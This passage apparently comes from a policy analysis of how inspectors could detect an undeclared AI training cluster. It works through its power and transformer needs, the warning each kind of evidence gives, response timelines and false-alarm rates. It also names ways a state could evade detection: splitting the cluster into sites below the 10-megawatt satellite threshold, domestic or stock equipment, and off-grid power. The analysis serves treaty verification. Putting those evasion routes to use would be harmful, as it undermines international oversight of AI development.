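A cluster of this size is no longer exceptional. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centers had the computing performance of 100,000 H100 chips in mid-2024, compared with 1.4 million for Colossus 2 in 2026. The owner could also obtain chips that outsiders have lost track of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, estimates that about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are unaccounted for, roughly ten times as many as the cluster would need.

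### The equipment it would need

The estimate of 130 megawatts in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* comes from Nvidia's datasheet for its H100 servers, so it leaves out most of the power for cooling the building. Epoch AI estimates that a data center uses 20 to 50% more power than its computers alone. The 99 AI sites it tracks average 30% more, which would bring this cluster to 169 megawatts.

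Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes because a site usually draws somewhat more current than its useful power requires. If useful power is 95% of the total, the cluster needs 178 megavolt-amperes of transformer capacity. Epoch AI's full range gives 164 to 205. The 160-megavolt-ampere unit from Hitachi Energy's planned factory would be enough only if cooling and other overheads stayed below about 17%. To keep the cluster running if a transformer failed, the owner could buy three units of about 90 megavolt-amperes, any two of which could carry the load.

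More efficient chips would reduce all of these figures. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* lists 151,000 H100-equivalents running on 133 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, up from 199,000 on 237 megawatts now. The table applies those ratios of power to computing capacity to a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and splits the original cluster between 20 sites.

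| Cluster | Power for computers (MW) | Whole site (MW) | Transformer capacity (MVA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s at one site | 130 | 169 | 178 |
| Chips as efficient as Eagle Mountain's | 88 | 115 | 120 |
| Chips as efficient as Omaha's in 2028 | 44 | 57 | 60 |
| 5,000 H100s at each of 20 sites | 6.5 each | 8.5 each | 9 each |

The Omaha projection implies that performance per watt will improve by a factor of about 1.65 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives 1.6, also from Epoch AI data. At 1.6, a cluster built about five and a half years later could match this one's performance with 10 megawatts instead of 130.

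The 20-site split is an example from the same paper, which predicts that AI developers will become able to train one model across many distant data centers. It argues that a government could afford the split even if it raised the cost by 30%. Each site would use about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes and need less transformer capacity than the smallest unit Hitachi Energy plans to make at its new plant, so ordinary distribution transformers might be enough.

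### How ordinary the purchase would look

Many industrial sites use this much power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The mines average 75 megawatts each, and some reach 500. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw large, steady loads. The 99 AI sites known to Epoch AI average 206 megawatts, slightly more than the hidden cluster would use.

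The order would also be too small to stand out in sales totals. Three transformers at $10 million to $20 million each would cost $30 million to $60 million, about 1% of the data-center orders that GE Vernova's electrification division received in the first half of 2026. If the owner built a power plant instead, its 169 megawatts would be less than 1% of the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova aims to produce in a year. An inspector would have to examine individual orders to find the cluster.

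### What satellites and power data could show

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Their main evidence is one test of an image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The perfect detection rate above 10 megawatts also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings the classifier would wrongly flag in a nationwide search. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single analysis and that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

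Cooling equipment gives a physical reason for a limit near 10 megawatts, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A data center with 10,000 H100s can fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out. A 1-megawatt site can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

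The example cluster is 13 times larger than the limit, but it might still go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they write that observers can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding the largest would be difficult. The limit also allows more computing power as chips become more efficient. With chips as efficient as those projected for Omaha, 10 megawatts would run about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

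Finding an unknown site is harder than checking a known one, even for the data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts that the Federation of American Scientists studied. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, an image from May 2024 shows fenced construction yards that could have been for almost anything at the time. More than five months later, the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data center there. Smaller sites attract less attention, and 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of AI computing power. More efficient chips would bring the example cluster below 100 megawatts.

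Electricity data have a similar weakness. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes in-person inspections of sites with unusually high power use, and notes that governments can share electricity data more easily than most intelligence. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation to get the data, and a steady load of 169 megawatts could belong to a smelter. Power use also reveals little until the cluster is almost ready to run. The utility's records of connection requests would give earlier warning, because a customer has to apply long before it draws power. Neither record would help if the site generated its own power off the grid.

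### Who could learn of the order, and when

In the earlier example with a 128-week lead time, the owner orders the transformers in week 0, breaks ground in week 40, receives them in week 128 and starts the cluster in week 144. Different observers would learn of the project at very different times.

An outside observer, such as a researcher or a foreign government using public sources, would probably not hear of the order. Customs records might reveal an imported transformer in week 128, but if the supplier were domestic, the observer would have to rely on imagery. The earlier calculations assumed that analysts recognize a data center as soon as ground is broken. In the Federation of American Scientists' list of construction stages, however, substations and cooling equipment appear just before commissioning. If analysts need to see that equipment, and it appears three-quarters of the way through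 construction, they would not recognize the site until week 118.

Domestic supply matters most in a country with a large transformer industry, such as China, where a fast manufacturer might deliver within a year. A foreign observer would then see neither the order nor a long wait.

An intelligence service might learn of the order from a payment, intercepted messages or someone at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests watching purchases of data-center components. Nobody can predict when the service would find out, so the calculation below uses week 52 for illustration. The service might be unable to show its evidence to other governments without exposing its source. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of letting third parties check such evidence as a drawback of intelligence work.

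An inspectorate with access to supplier records could learn of an order much sooner. If manufacturers had to report large orders every quarter, an order would wait six or seven weeks on average before the inspectorate saw it. If identifying the user took another five or six weeks, the total delay would be the 12 weeks assumed earlier. The US Blue Lantern programme offers a partial model. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, its officials check some defense exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery.

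These records would be only as reliable as the suppliers. A state-owned manufacturer could leave an order out of its report if its government were breaking the agreement. Inspectors would need to compare the reports with other records, such as the factory's steel purchases and the log of its high-voltage test bay.

### Whether the warning leaves time to act

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to confirm the suspicion and respond. No AI inspectorate exists yet, so the durations here are assumptions.

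| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Written inquiry to the government concerned, and its reply | 8 |
| Inspection request and agreement on access | 10 |
| Inspection and report | 4 |
| Decision by the parties to the agreement | 12 |
| Response takes effect | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

An observer would have to identify the cluster by week 102 to stop it before it starts in week 144. The results below add 42 weeks to each observer's date.

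| First usable evidence | Identified in week | Response complete in week | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in supplier records | 12 | 54 | 90 weeks before |
| Intelligence about the purchase | 52 | 94 | 50 weeks before |
| Imagery of cooling and substation | 118 | 160 | 16 weeks after |
| Customs record | 128 | 170 | 26 weeks after |
| Meter readings | 144 | 186 | 42 weeks after |

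The first row is too optimistic, because the inspection would take place in weeks 30 to 34, before the builder breaks ground in week 40. Inspectors would find an empty field and a legal order for transformers. They could instead send the inquiry at once and inspect in week 66, when the foundations might show how many rows of computers the building will hold. The response would then be complete in week 90, still 54 weeks before the start.

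Supplier records could help even when equipment is not ordered before ground-breaking. With a lead time of 52 weeks, an inspectorate that identified the order after 12 weeks would have 56 weeks of warning, 14 more than the 42-week response requires. A replacement order for transformers taken from stock, as in the earlier example, would give only four weeks of warning. If a treaty allowed short-notice "challenge" inspections like those for chemical weapons, and inspectors got in after two weeks instead of ten, the whole response would take 34 weeks, but an observer relying on late imagery would still be eight weeks too late.

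Being late matters less if the agreement limits the total computation in a training run instead of banning the cluster itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals with such limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. If training uses 40% of that, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in seven hours, 10²⁵ in three days and 10²⁷ in 41 weeks. Under the 10²⁷ limit, identifying the cluster by week 143 would be early enough, so imagery or a customs record could be sufficient. Under the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ limits, the response would have to be complete almost as soon as the cluster started.

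### Missed clusters and false alarms

An inspectorate can miss fewer clusters by asking about more orders, but most of the additional orders will be innocent. Suppose manufacturers report 500 orders a year large enough for this cluster, and one of them is for an undeclared site. A broad rule that flags 80% of hidden clusters and 10% of ordinary orders would produce about 50 false alarms a year. A narrow rule that flags 40% of hidden clusters and 2% of ordinary orders would produce about ten.

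Inspecting 50 innocent sites a year would be a lot, given that the New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia provided for 18 inspections a year. Written inquiries could reduce the number. If the answers cleared 80% of the ordinary orders that the broad rule flagged, about ten would remain for inspection. Even if the owner of a hidden cluster deceived them a quarter of the time, inspectors would have a 60% chance of visiting the right site, compared with 40% if they used the narrow rule and inspected every order it flagged.

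About 6% of the sites inspectors visited would then be hidden clusters. Inspections with that success rate are worthwhile if missing a cluster is more than about 18 times as bad as a needless inspection. That seems likely for an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, though sanctions would need much stronger evidence.

Closer observation from outside would not rule out every false alarm. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, probably one that uses about 700 megawatts. The heat is plainly visible, but heat alone does not distinguish a bitcoin mine from an AI cluster. Inspectors might have to go inside to tell, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some data centers run classified government networks.

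A government might refuse inspectors access to a military site even if it had no AI chips there. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That would make it harder to block an inspection, but could also turn a false alarm into a serious dispute. Letting inspectors look for AI chips without seeing the rest of the site would reduce this risk.

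No rule for flagging suspicious orders would catch a cluster if its equipment came from stock or was ordered for many small sites. Inspectors would then depend more on tracking the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring both equipment and chips but predicts that chips would be the more reliable target, since fewer than 20 factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. That search would still have to find up to a million chips that had already left the factories, and an unexplained transformer order could help inspectors decide where to look.
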